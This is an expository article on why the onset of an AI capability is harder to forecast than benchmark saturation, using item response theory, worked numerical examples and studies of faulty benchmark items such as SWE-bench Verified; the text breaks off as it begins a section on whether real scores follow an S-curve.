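# Why the onset of an AI capability is hard to forecast and the saturation of a benchmark is easier

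## What onset and saturation mean, and how item response models describe them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, used to test AI models. A model either passes or fails each item, and its score is the share it passes. Forecasters use past scores to predict the onset of a capability, which is when a capability such as writing a working computer program first appears. They also try to predict the saturation of a benchmark, which is when it no longer distinguishes between the best models, usually because they all score near the maximum. Onset matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a developer who wants safeguards in place before a model can help with a cyberattack needs to know roughly when that will be.

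Psychologists and educational testers developed item response theory, a branch of statistics, to separate a test taker's ability from a question's difficulty. It places AI models and benchmark questions on the same scale, so onset and saturation can be defined precisely enough to compare them.

### The claim that averages are predictable and arrivals are not

Many researchers hold that broad measures of AI performance are forecastable while the arrival of particular capabilities is not. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, set out this view from inside the AI company Anthropic. They began with scaling laws, the regularities by which a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power behind it. Against that smooth curve they placed three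 abrupt ones:

- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time in every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%.
- Gopher, from DeepMind, stayed under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, in all versions below 6 billion parameters. The 280-billion version reached 60%.
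- A family of Google models for writing programs went from 6% to 13% of correct programs when its size doubled to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

Ganguli and colleagues' explanation was that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the model's overall output changes slowly. They compared a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. The analogy explains why single tasks are more erratic than averages, but not why a task should be harder to forecast when scores start to rise than when they level off. They also wrote that it was unclear when and why the jumps happen.

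Two years later, the claim had shifted from prediction error to benchmarks. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which had advisers from 30 countries, judged that scale partly predicts aggregate performance across many tasks. It said it was unclear whether anyone could reliably predict far in advance if and when a specific capability would appear. The report used MMLU as an example of steady improvement on broad tests, but Ganguli and colleagues had used it as an example of a sudden jump in a specific capability, so the distinction between aggregate performance and specific capabilities was never firm.

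In the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that "specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily," but add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that it is possible to predict when capabilities emerge within a training run. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Because the jump came from a change in prompting, the date of onset depends on both the model and how people test it.

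All these versions of the claim compare something broad with something narrow. A forecaster who finds saturation easy to predict and onset hard is usually also comparing the late part of a curve with its early part. Either difference could make onset seem harder to predict, and separating the two requires a description of a single item.

### One item on a scale of ability

A model passes the item "What is 347 + 585?" if it answers 932 and fails otherwise. If all three-digit additions are about equally hard, GPT-3's 8% accuracy over many such sums is also its chance of passing this one.

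The simplest item response model gives each AI model one number, its ability, and each item one number, its difficulty. The chance P that the model passes the item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of passing depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty, so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, and its unit is the logit. An 8% chance means that ability is 2.4 logits below the item's difficulty, and an 80% chance means that it is 1.4 logits above, so GPT-3's ability on three-digit addition rose by 3.8 logits between its 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions.

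The difficulty of each item is estimated from models' results, so nobody has to judge it in advance. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), starts from a table with a row for every model and a column for every item, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a fail. A statistical program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. Estimating the properties of items this way is called calibration. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, and so doesn't change any model's chance of passing an item.

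The one-parameter formula is also called the Rasch model, after Georg Rasch, who valued it for a property that matters for forecasting. Dividing one model's odds of passing an item by another model's odds of passing the same item cancels the item's difficulty and leaves exp(ability of the first − ability of the second). The ratio of their odds is therefore the same on easy items and hard ones. If that held for AI models, a forecaster could measure general ability on items that models already pass and use it to predict performance on an item that none passes yet, provided the difficulty of that item were known.

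This holds only to the extent that one number can describe a model's ability. Truong and Koyejo warn that benchmarks are rarely homogeneous, and that two models with the same average score may be strong on different items, one in reasoning and the other in factual recall. If addition depends on a skill that develops separately from general ability, then general ability does not determine when addition appears, even when its difficulty is known exactly. This alone could make Ganguli and colleagues' claim true.

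### Discrimination, guessing and faulty items

Real items differ in more than difficulty. On some, a small gain in ability turns failure into success; on others the chance creeps up. Discrimination, the second parameter, multiplies the gap and so sets the steepness of the curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Multiple-choice items need a third parameter, because a model that knows nothing still picks the right option sometimes. With four options this floor is about 25%. The curve then runs from the floor up to 100%:

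P = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The fourth parameter is a ceiling, for items that even very able models do not always pass, whether because the wording is ambiguous or because the marking is unreliable:

P = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted this four-parameter version to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They call the ceiling feasibility. They estimated the parameters with neural networks and predicted 80% of passes and fails correctly, compared with 71 to 72% for the same formula with conventional methods. But twelve results per item are little evidence for estimating four parameters, so the estimates are better suited to comparing whole benchmarks than to establishing the ceiling of any one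 item.

The addition item shows what each parameter does. Suppose it has a difficulty of 2, a discrimination of 2 and four possible answers, and the marking program sometimes misreads a correct reply, so the ceiling is 92%. Models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 then have the following chances of passing.

| Parameters in use | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
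| Difficulty 2, discrimination 2 | 1.8% | 50.0% | 98.2% |
| The same, with a floor of 25% | 26.3% | 62.5% | 98.7% |
| The same, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 92% | 26.2% | 58.5% | 90.8% |

With a floor and a ceiling, the model whose ability equals the difficulty passes 58.5% of the time, halfway between the two limits. Difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model passes half the time only if we ignore guessing and faulty marking. The limits change the weakest model's pass rate most. It has a 1.8% chance of working out the sum, so it passes barely more often than a model that guesses blindly. This is why scores near the floor give little statistical information about ability.

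A model's expected score on a whole benchmark is the average of its chances of answering each item correctly, and plotting that average against ability gives the benchmark's score curve. Researchers often have only the final scores, not the results for each item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore treats each benchmark as a single item and fits an S-shaped curve of the same family to whole-benchmark scores. The fit gives a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on a common scale. The resulting ranking of models broadly matches users' experience, with OpenAI's GPT-5 above its earlier model o3.

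The shortcut ignores differences in difficulty among items. A benchmark with half trivial and half nearly impossible items can have the same overall difficulty as one whose items are all moderately hard. Truong and Koyejo describe a fuller model, which draws the difficulty of each item from a distribution with an average and spread specific to the benchmark. A single curve fitted to whole-benchmark scores estimates something like the average, and the spread affects its slope.

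### What counts as the arrival of a capability

People use "onset" for at least four different events: one success in many tries, a score detectably above the floor, a 50% pass rate, and reliability good enough for use. We can use the addition item to date them. Suppose its difficulty and discrimination are still 2, it requires a written answer so that the floor is zero, and its marking is corrected so that the ceiling is 100%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the ability of the best available model rises by one unit a year. A pass rate of P then arrives ln(P / (1 − P)) / 2 years after the best model's ability reaches 2. If P is below 50%, this number is negative, and the pass rate arrives that much earlier.

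The most permissive meaning of onset is one success in many tries. It suits cases in which a user can check the result and try again, since one working answer may then be enough. If each try succeeds with chance P, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With 100 tries, this chance reaches one half when P is 0.69%, 30 months before the best model's ability equals the item's difficulty. With 10,000 tries, it reaches one half 57 months before. Because the formula never gives a chance of exactly zero, this kind of onset has no date until someone fixes the number of tries. Actual models also repeat the same mistakes, so extra tries help less than the calculation implies.

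Blind guessing soon produces a correct answer on a multiple-choice test, so the natural question is whether the score is detectably above what guessing would give. On 100 four-option additions, a guesser gets 25 right on average and scores 33 or more less than 5% of the time. A model whose expected score is 33 has an ability of about 0.94, and the best model reaches that level 13 months before its ability equals the difficulty of the additions.

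This date depends on how many questions the test has. MMLU has 14,042 by Zhou and colleagues' count, so the standard error of a guesser's score is under 0.4 percentage points, and a score of 26% is distinguishable from luck. Ganguli and colleagues described the smaller Gopher models, which scored below 30%, as a little better than chance, and placed the jump later. If onset is the point where a score becomes detectably better than chance, those models may already have been past it.

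Item response theory conventionally uses a 50% pass rate, which for written answers is the rate expected when ability equals the item's difficulty. Measurements of time horizon also commonly use 50%. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The 50% threshold is useful statistically because the curve's position is easiest to estimate at its middle, but few people would call a tool that fails half the time capable of the job.

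How reliable a model must be depends on the use, and the level chosen can move the date of onset by more than a year. Bengio and colleagues report that the best models of 2025 completed 2.5-hour software tasks half the time, but reached 80% success only on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. The difference is between 2.3 and 2.9 doublings in task length. At one doubling every seven months, the pace the same report gives for the preceding six years, success on a 2.5-hour task would rise from 50% to 80% in about 16 to 20 months. A faster pace would shorten this time proportionally. They note that even 80% is likely too low for unattended work in many professional settings. For the addition item, 99% is a reasonable requirement because anyone with a calculator expects near-perfect results. The best model reaches that level 28 months after its ability equals the item's difficulty.

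GPT-3 shows the same pattern across model sizes instead of over time. If onset means a clearly non-zero score, it had occurred by 13 billion parameters on three-digit addition. The pass rate reached 50% somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and even the 175-billion-parameter model did not add reliably.

### What counts as a saturated benchmark

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of what drives saturation, found no agreed working definition of it. If a benchmark has 100 written-answer additions, all with the difficulty and discrimination used above, and its answer key is wrong for eight of them, its ceiling is 92%.

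A fixed score, such as 90%, is the simplest criterion for saturation and the easiest to put in a forecast. The best model reaches it 23 months after its ability equals the difficulty. But errors in the test can change the date greatly. If the answer key were wrong for eleven additions, the ceiling would be 89% and the benchmark would never saturate by this criterion, however able the models became.

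Setting the bar at a fixed share of the ceiling removes that problem. Ninety per cent of 92% is 82.8%, and the best model passes that mark after 13 months. But this requires knowing the ceiling, which means auditing the items or waiting to see where scores level off.

Under the remaining criterion, a benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. Akhtar and colleagues use this definition but also require scores to be close to the ceiling. They call a benchmark stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, since a better kind of model may yet spread the scores out again. Reaching human level does not count as saturation for them, because models can pass that level and still differ measurably from one another. They test whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is larger than chance variation would explain.

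A larger benchmark stays useful for longer, even if its questions are no harder. Suppose the fifth-best model always trails the best by half a unit of ability. On the 100 additions, the gap between their scores becomes too small to distinguish from noise, by the conventional 95% standard, 14 months after the best model's ability equals the questions' difficulty. On 1,000 such additions with the same proportion of wrong answer keys, this takes 24 months.

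Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison. This turns 100 questions into 10, too few for the 100 additions ever to have separated the two models. When they counted every question in full instead, the order of their 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five grades. They also use the highest score so far as a stand-in for the unknown ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. Their measure is therefore sound for ranking benchmarks but weak for dating the saturation of any one of them.

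Here are the dates for the addition items side by side, measured in months from the day the best model's ability equals the items' difficulty.

| Meaning | Months |
|---|---|
| Onset: an even chance of one success in 100 tries | −30 |
| Onset: a score detectably above guessing on 100 four-option items | −13 |
| Onset: a 50% pass rate | 0 |
| Onset: a 99% pass rate | +28 |
| Saturation: 90% of the ceiling | +13 |
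| Saturation: best and fifth-best models inseparable on 100 items | +14 |
| Saturation: a score of 90% | +23 |

Two forecasters who agreed on every parameter and on the pace of progress could still differ by nearly five years about onset, and by less than one about saturation, because they defined the terms differently. Slower progress or lower discrimination would widen both gaps. The gap is larger for onset because people place it anywhere from the first lucky success to dependable use, whereas they use saturation to mean some point near the top of the curve. In the strictest sense, onset even comes after saturation, since the best model reaches 99% reliability at addition only once the benchmark has saturated by all three criteria. Some of the reputed difficulty of forecasting onset is therefore disagreement over what the word means, which better data would not settle. A forecaster can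 remove that part by stating the pass rate, the number of tries and the testing conditions in advance.

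## Why the shape of the score curve does not explain the difference

Suppose forecasters define onset as a score of 10% and saturation as a score of 90%. Onset might still be harder to predict, but the S-shape of the score curve would not explain why. The curve is almost flat while models are weak, so their scores give little sign of the climb ahead. It is just as flat at the top, however, and under fairly simple conditions the two ends are exact mirror images.

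### Averaging the item curves

For n items with a discrimination of 1, no guessing and no faulty items, the average of the item curves is

score = (1/n) × the sum over all items of 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty of the item)))

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) use this form, with a separate discrimination for each item, to predict language models' scores from the computing power used to train them. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Any bend in the score curve then comes from the items.

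If all the items are equally difficult, the score curve is the same as the curve for one item, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 × ln 9, or 4.4 logits. If difficulties vary, models master the items at different abilities and the average rises more slowly. When the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the average has no exact formula, but this is a good approximation:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − mean difficulty) / sqrt(1 + π × variance / 8)))

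*GPCA* (2020), a paper on neural-network design that uses the same average, gives the derivation. An item's curve is nearly the same as the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with a variance of 8/π. In effect, a model passes when its ability plus a random disturbance exceeds the item's difficulty. Difficulty also varies randomly between items, and the variances of independent normal variables add, so the total variance is 8/π plus the variance of the difficulties. Converting back to the original type of curve gives the square root in the formula.

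The spread of a benchmark is the standard deviation of its items' difficulties. With a spread of 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1.05 and the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.6 logits; with a spread of 2, the square root is 1.60 and the climb takes about 7.0. Computing the average numerically gives 6.8 for the wider benchmark, so the formula slightly overestimates the climb. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, replaced π/8 (0.393) with a fitted constant of 0.368 and kept the relative error below 2% over a wide range. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the best constant depends on the range considered. The error doesn't affect the comparison between onset and saturation, because it is the same size at both ends.

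*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* interprets the slope of a benchmark's score curve as the spread of its tasks' difficulties, but a curve can also be shallow because the items discriminate weakly. A benchmark with a difficulty spread of 2 and a discrimination of 1 has almost the same score curve as one whose items are all equally difficult and have a discrimination of 0.62. As models improve, they master the items of the first benchmark one after another, while their chances on all the items of the second rise gradually together. This difference matters for forecasting a particular item but not for forecasting the total score.

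### The two ends are mirror images

The item curve L(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) gives the chance of passing an item when ability exceeds its difficulty by x. The proof needs one property of this curve, L(−x) = 1 − L(x), so a model x below an item's difficulty passes as often as a model x above it fails.

Suppose the difficulties are symmetric around their mean, m, so for every item with difficulty m + d there is another with difficulty m − d. Compare a weak model with ability m − x and a strong one with ability m + x on one such pair.

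- The strong model passes the two items with chances L(x − d) and L(x + d).
- The weak model passes them with chances L(−x − d) and L(−x + d), which equal 1 − L(x + d) and 1 − L(x − d).

The weak model's expected passes on the pair therefore equal the strong model's expected failures. Adding up all the pairs gives

score at (m − x) = 1 − score at (m + x)

The score curve is unchanged by a half-turn about its midpoint. With a spread of 0.5, the climb from 1% to 10% takes about 2.5 logits, as does the climb from 90% to 99%. Chance variation in a score is also the same at 10% as at 90%, and so is statistical information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives an item's information as the square of its discrimination times P × (1 − P), which stays the same when P and 1 − P are swapped. A forecaster who knew the curve and the pace of progress could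 therefore date onset and saturation equally well. Uncertainty about the pace would make saturation harder to date, because it comes later.

Actual benchmarks meet these conditions only roughly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, and found that item discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. The two ends of the curve still mirror each other if easy and hard items have the same mix of discriminations. If the hard items discriminate less, saturation is more gradual than onset.

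Skewed item difficulties also make the curve asymmetric, but the skew can go either way. A long tail of easy items makes the score start to rise early and slowly, which gives forecasters more notice of onset. A long tail of hard items delays completion. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) says the hard tail is the general pattern, with most items solved quickly and a few left unsolved for long periods, but it offers no measurements of its own. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) plotted pass rates on tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. On CoreBench Hard, SciCode and two other benchmarks, the tasks were concentrated at the hard end with a thinner tail of easy ones, while another benchmark leaned toward easy tasks.

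Pass rates are weak evidence about whether a benchmark's difficulties are skewed, because they depend on which models took the test. A symmetric set of difficulties produces mostly low pass rates when models are weak and mostly high ones a few years later, when models have improved. Estimates of the difficulties themselves are better evidence. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks and found that 10 departed substantially from even spacing. Their measure does not show how many of those 10 are skewed, because a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution also departs from even spacing.

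If a general asymmetry in the curve is not responsible, four other explanations remain:

- Forecasters usually predict saturation from the steep middle of the curve and onset from its flat beginning.
- Guessing creates a floor under low scores and hides the first gains.
- Nobody knows the difficulty of an item that every model fails. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, its estimated difficulty tends towards plus infinity, while that of an item every model passes tends towards minus infinity. The mathematics is symmetric again, but a forecaster has no need to predict when models will pass items they already pass.
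- People compare the onset of one task with the saturation of an average over many tasks.

The item response model is enough to test the comparison between one task and an average.

### One item compared with an average

The usual claim compares the first success on one item with an average score nearing its maximum. These differ both in the stage of progress and in whether they concern one item or an average, so a fair comparison has to vary the two separately.

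Suppose the best model's ability rises by one logit a year, as in the earlier examples. A forecaster knows this rate but has misjudged the difficulty of each item by a random amount with a standard deviation of one logit. On a single item, an error of one logit shifts the whole predicted curve by a year, so the predicted dates for a 10% pass rate and a 90% pass rate are both off by a year.

On a benchmark of 200 items with a spread of 2, some items turn out harder than expected and others easier, so most of the mistakes cancel. The typical error in the date of a 10% score falls to about 0.11 logits, or a little over a month. By symmetry, the error for a 90% score is the same. Both are larger than the 1/sqrt(200), or 0.07 logits, that would result if every mistake affected the score equally, because only items near the model's current ability have much effect.

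Averaging cannot cancel a mistake that all the items share. If every item draws on a skill that models acquire later than expected, scores on the whole benchmark will rise later than expected. If a tenth of the variance in the forecaster's mistakes is common to all items, the typical error for the benchmark rises to about four months, and adding more items would barely reduce it.

| Typical error in the forecast date | First appearance (10%) | Near-completion (90%) |
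|---|---|---|
| One item | 12 months | 12 months |
| Average of 200 items, independent mistakes | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |
| Average of 200 items, a tenth of the variance shared | 4 months | 4 months |

In this calculation, forecasting an average score instead of the result on one item reduces the error by a factor of three to nine, while forecasting saturation instead of onset makes no difference. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the error is shared across items, and there is good evidence that some of it is, because some errors affect a whole benchmark at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

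Shared errors also affect groups of items inside a benchmark. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the simplest item response model by placing every language model and item on a map and using the distance between them to help calculate the chance of passing. This allows two language models with similar overall scores to be good at different groups of items. Such differences partly cancel in the total score, but they fully affect a forecast for any one group.

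The point at which a model can do a single task almost perfectly gets less attention than the point at which it can first do the task, but it is also hard to predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models passed 96% to 98% of the prompts on a single try. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Someone who correctly forecast when the average would reach 96% would still not know when a model could reliably do a single task such as counting the mugs.

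### The first items solved and the last ones left

People often use "onset" to mean the first time any model solves an item, which is a more extreme event than a score of 10%. The equivalent event for saturation is a model solving the last item, and forecasters seldom try to predict when that will happen.

Suppose a forecaster knows that a benchmark's 200 items come from a distribution with a spread of 2 logits, but doesn't know how difficult any particular item is. The easiest item should lie about 5.5 logits below the mean and the hardest about 5.5 above it, each give or take 0.8. If models improve by one logit a year, the forecaster will typically be wrong by about ten months on when they will pass either item half the time. The date of a 90% score is uncertain by only about two months, because it depends on many items. Much of the apparent advantage in forecasting saturation could therefore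 come from defining saturation by a 90% score and onset by a single item.

Faulty items make it harder to predict when models will solve the last problems in a benchmark, and some of those problems will never be solved. The best documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes hidden tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved. It examined 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid.

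OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit that found a higher proportion of faulty problems. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned. These roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark. Over the preceding six months the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a forecaster who expected it to approach 100% would have misread this small gain as a slowdown in AI progress.

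Models sometimes pass faulty items, so these items do not simply lower the maximum score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, in at least one case by using knowledge from its training of how the software had later changed. On a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If both figures are right, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The last few points of such a benchmark therefore can't be used to predict when models will master the hardest software problems.

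Even a few mislabelled answers have the same effect. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of the 165 questions (4%) it examined in GPQA Diamond, an expert-written multiple-choice science test, as probably mislabelled. Six questions hardly affect the date of a 90% score. But good models should fail them more often than sound questions, so they make up a growing share of the unsolved questions as scores rise. The first passes can also mislead, because a lucky guess or a lax test can produce one before the capability exists. A forecaster can still avoid the problem near the ceiling by forecasting a slightly lower score.

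### How the choice of items moves onset

Benchmark designers decide how early a score begins to rise, because they choose how much the items vary in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items with a mean difficulty of 4, and a model has an ability of 0. The model passes about 4 items if the spread of difficulty is 0.5, and 13 or 14 if the spread is 2. The mean difficulty is the same in both cases, but the wider spread includes more items easy enough for a weak model to pass.

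The wider benchmark therefore shows progress earlier. Models reach 10 passes at an ability of about −0.4 on it and 0.9 on the narrow one. If ability grows by one logit a year, they reach 10 passes 16 months sooner on the wider benchmark but 190 passes 16 months later. Both spreads that Truong and colleagues report for individual multiple-choice benchmarks, 0.19 and 0.55, are close to the narrow case.

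*GIM* (2026) describes a benchmark of 820 items. The strongest system tested had an estimated ability of about 1.63, well below the difficulty of many of the items. A forecaster can follow progress on the easier items before systems can solve the hard ones.

Many authors do the opposite and discard whatever current models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example. Nearly 1,000 experts submitted academic questions, and several leading models attempted each one before any person reviewed it. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. After two rounds of expert review, 2,500 were published in the exam.

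OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, and its o1 model scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the correct answers to randomness, since a model may fail a question once and guess it correctly the next time, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Suppose a similar filter keeps an item in the wide benchmark only if five models with an ability of 0 each fail it once. About 158 of the 200 items survive, and a sixth model of the same ability passes four or five of them instead of 13 or 14. The filter delays a 5% score by about a year but a 95% score by only about four months, because it removes mostly easy items and keeps nearly all the hard ones. The start of the score curve therefore no longer mirrors the end, since the filter hides early progress.

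Models could already answer some graduate-level questions when Phan and colleagues collected questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, but the benchmark's filter removed those, which delayed the rise in scores. A later jump in scores therefore dates progress on questions chosen because earlier models failed them, not the first appearance of expert knowledge. Phan and colleagues observed that models had recently gone from near zero to near perfect on other benchmarks in a short time, and a lack of easy questions helps produce that pattern.

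Benchmark maintainers can repeat the selection each time they update a test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, announced in October that it had removed saturated questions from its knowledge test. It also replaced *Humanity's Last Exam* in its index with a refined set of 1,000 questions. These changes keep it possible to tell the leading models apart. But removing questions that most models pass lowers every model's score, so a forecaster who joins the old scores to the new ones will see a decline even though the models did not get worse.

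### Benchmarks that level off and rise again

Some benchmarks combine easy and hard items with few in between. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 0 logits and half a difficulty of 8. As ability rises from −2 to 2, the score climbs from 6% to 44%. It gains only 12 points as ability rises from 2 to 6, then climbs from 56% to 94% as ability rises from 6 to 10. If ability rises by one logit a year, the slow stretch lasts four years.

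With equal clusters, the two halves of the curve are still mirror images, so its two ends are equally hard to forecast. The middle can mislead a forecaster, who may see the score settle near 50% and conclude that the benchmark has reached its ceiling or that progress has stalled, even though ability has been rising at the same pace throughout. The second climb then looks like a sudden onset. A benchmark on this plateau would count as stagnated under Akhtar and colleagues' definition if its top models were indistinguishable.

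Sun and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They ran 12 language models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each item in most of their 25 benchmarks. For the benchmarks that test agents, they used published results. They scaled the item difficulties in each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. On eight of the 25, the largest gap between neighbouring items covered at least a tenth of the scale. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that developers often use to monitor training, the five largest gaps together covered half the scale. Having few items only partly explains such gaps, since HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, had a single gap of 0.165.

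They also proved that a gap can hide progress completely. If a model improves only on tasks within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no statistical test of its scores is guaranteed to detect the improvement better than chance, however many times the model repeats the benchmark. The theorem allows a model to improve in one band and nowhere else, but in an item response model a gain in ability raises the chance of passing every item at least slightly. This is why the two-cluster score still gains 12 points on its plateau. Gaps should hide the most when progress is narrow, as it may be when developers train a model on one kind of problem.

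Adding questions can directly narrow the gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to make them easier or harder, and estimated the difficulty of each new question from the results of models of known ability. Three new questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Where gaps remain, results for individual questions can help explain a plateau. If the best models pass nearly all of one group of questions and almost none of another, checking the failed group will show whether its questions are faulty or just hard. If the questions are sound, the score can rise again.

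## Why saturation can be extrapolated from mid-range scores

People usually start asking when a benchmark will saturate after the best models already pass many of its items. By then, forecasters have several scores from the steep part of the curve, and the remaining gain is small compared with the gain already observed.

### From three scores to a date

Suppose a benchmark has 200 written-answer items, all equally difficult and with a discrimination of 1. The best model passes 54 items (27%) at first, 100 (50%) six months later, and 146 (73%) six months after that. The formula ln(P / (1 − P)) converts these scores to almost exactly −1, 0 and +1 logits, so ability is rising by one logit every six months.

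A score of 90% corresponds to ln 9, or 2.2 logits. The best model therefore has to gain another 1.2 logits, which takes just over seven months at the same pace. The score already measures the gap between ability and difficulty, so the forecaster doesn't need a separate estimate of the items' difficulty. If the items vary in difficulty, the score curve is flatter but keeps nearly the same shape, and the pace measured from the scores already includes the flattening.

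Chance affects each of the three scores. The standard error of a score P on n items is sqrt(P × (1 − P) / n). Near P, a small change in the score changes the logit by 1 / (P × (1 − P)) times as much, which gives

standard error in logits ≈ 1 / sqrt(n × P × (1 − P))

This is smallest at a score of 50%, where it comes to 0.14 logits for 200 items. At 27% and 73% it is 0.16. The error in the forecast date then follows in three steps:

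1. The estimated pace is half the difference between the last and first readings, so its standard error is 0.11 logits per six months.
2. The 90% mark lies 2.2 six-month steps after the middle reading, so the error in the pace counts 2.2 times and contributes 0.25 logits. The average level of the three readings contributes another 0.09. The two errors are independent, and together they come to 0.26 logits.
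3. At one logit per six months, 0.26 logits is 1.6 months. A 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side.

The forecast is therefore seven months, give or take three. With 2,000 items instead of 200, the margin would shrink to one month.

### What the forecast assumes

The three-month margin covers only chance variation in individual passes and fails. The forecast also assumes that ability keeps growing by the same number of logits per month, that the ceiling is 100%, and that people keep testing models the same way. An error in any of these assumptions can shift the forecast more than chance does.

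| What differs from the example | Months from the last reading to 90% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3 |
| Ability grows twice as fast after the last reading | 3.6 |
| Ability grows half as fast after the last reading | 14.5 |
| The ceiling is 94% | 10.5 |
| The ceiling is 92% | 13.4 |
| The ceiling is 89% | never |
| New testing conditions add half a logit | 4.2 |
| The score itself rises in a straight line | 4.4 |

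The ceiling is the hardest of these to estimate, because mid-range scores hardly reveal it. A curve with a ceiling of 92% fits all three scores to within one percentage point, while chance alone typically moves each score by about three points. A forecaster who wrongly assumes a ceiling of 100% will therefore see no sign of the mistake in the scores and will expect saturation six months too early. It is safer to forecast when the best model will reach 90% of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 92%, that happens after about five months, only two or three months from the original forecast.

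Testing conditions change when developers give models more time to reason, better tools or more attempts. A change that raises scores by half a logit makes every later date three months earlier. If it falls between two of the readings, it also distorts the estimated pace, because the forecaster will mistake a one-time gain for part of a continuing trend.

The last row of the table uses the unchanged scores of 27%, 50% and 73%, which also lie on a straight line rising 23 points every six months. If extended, this line reaches 90% after 4.4 months and 100% after seven. We cannot tell from mid-range scores which of the two curves is right, because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle.

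### Whether real scores follow an S-curve

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared straight-line and S-shaped growth on five well-known benchmarks. He fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (an asymmetric S-curve) to the best score so far at each date between 2019 and 2025. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter.

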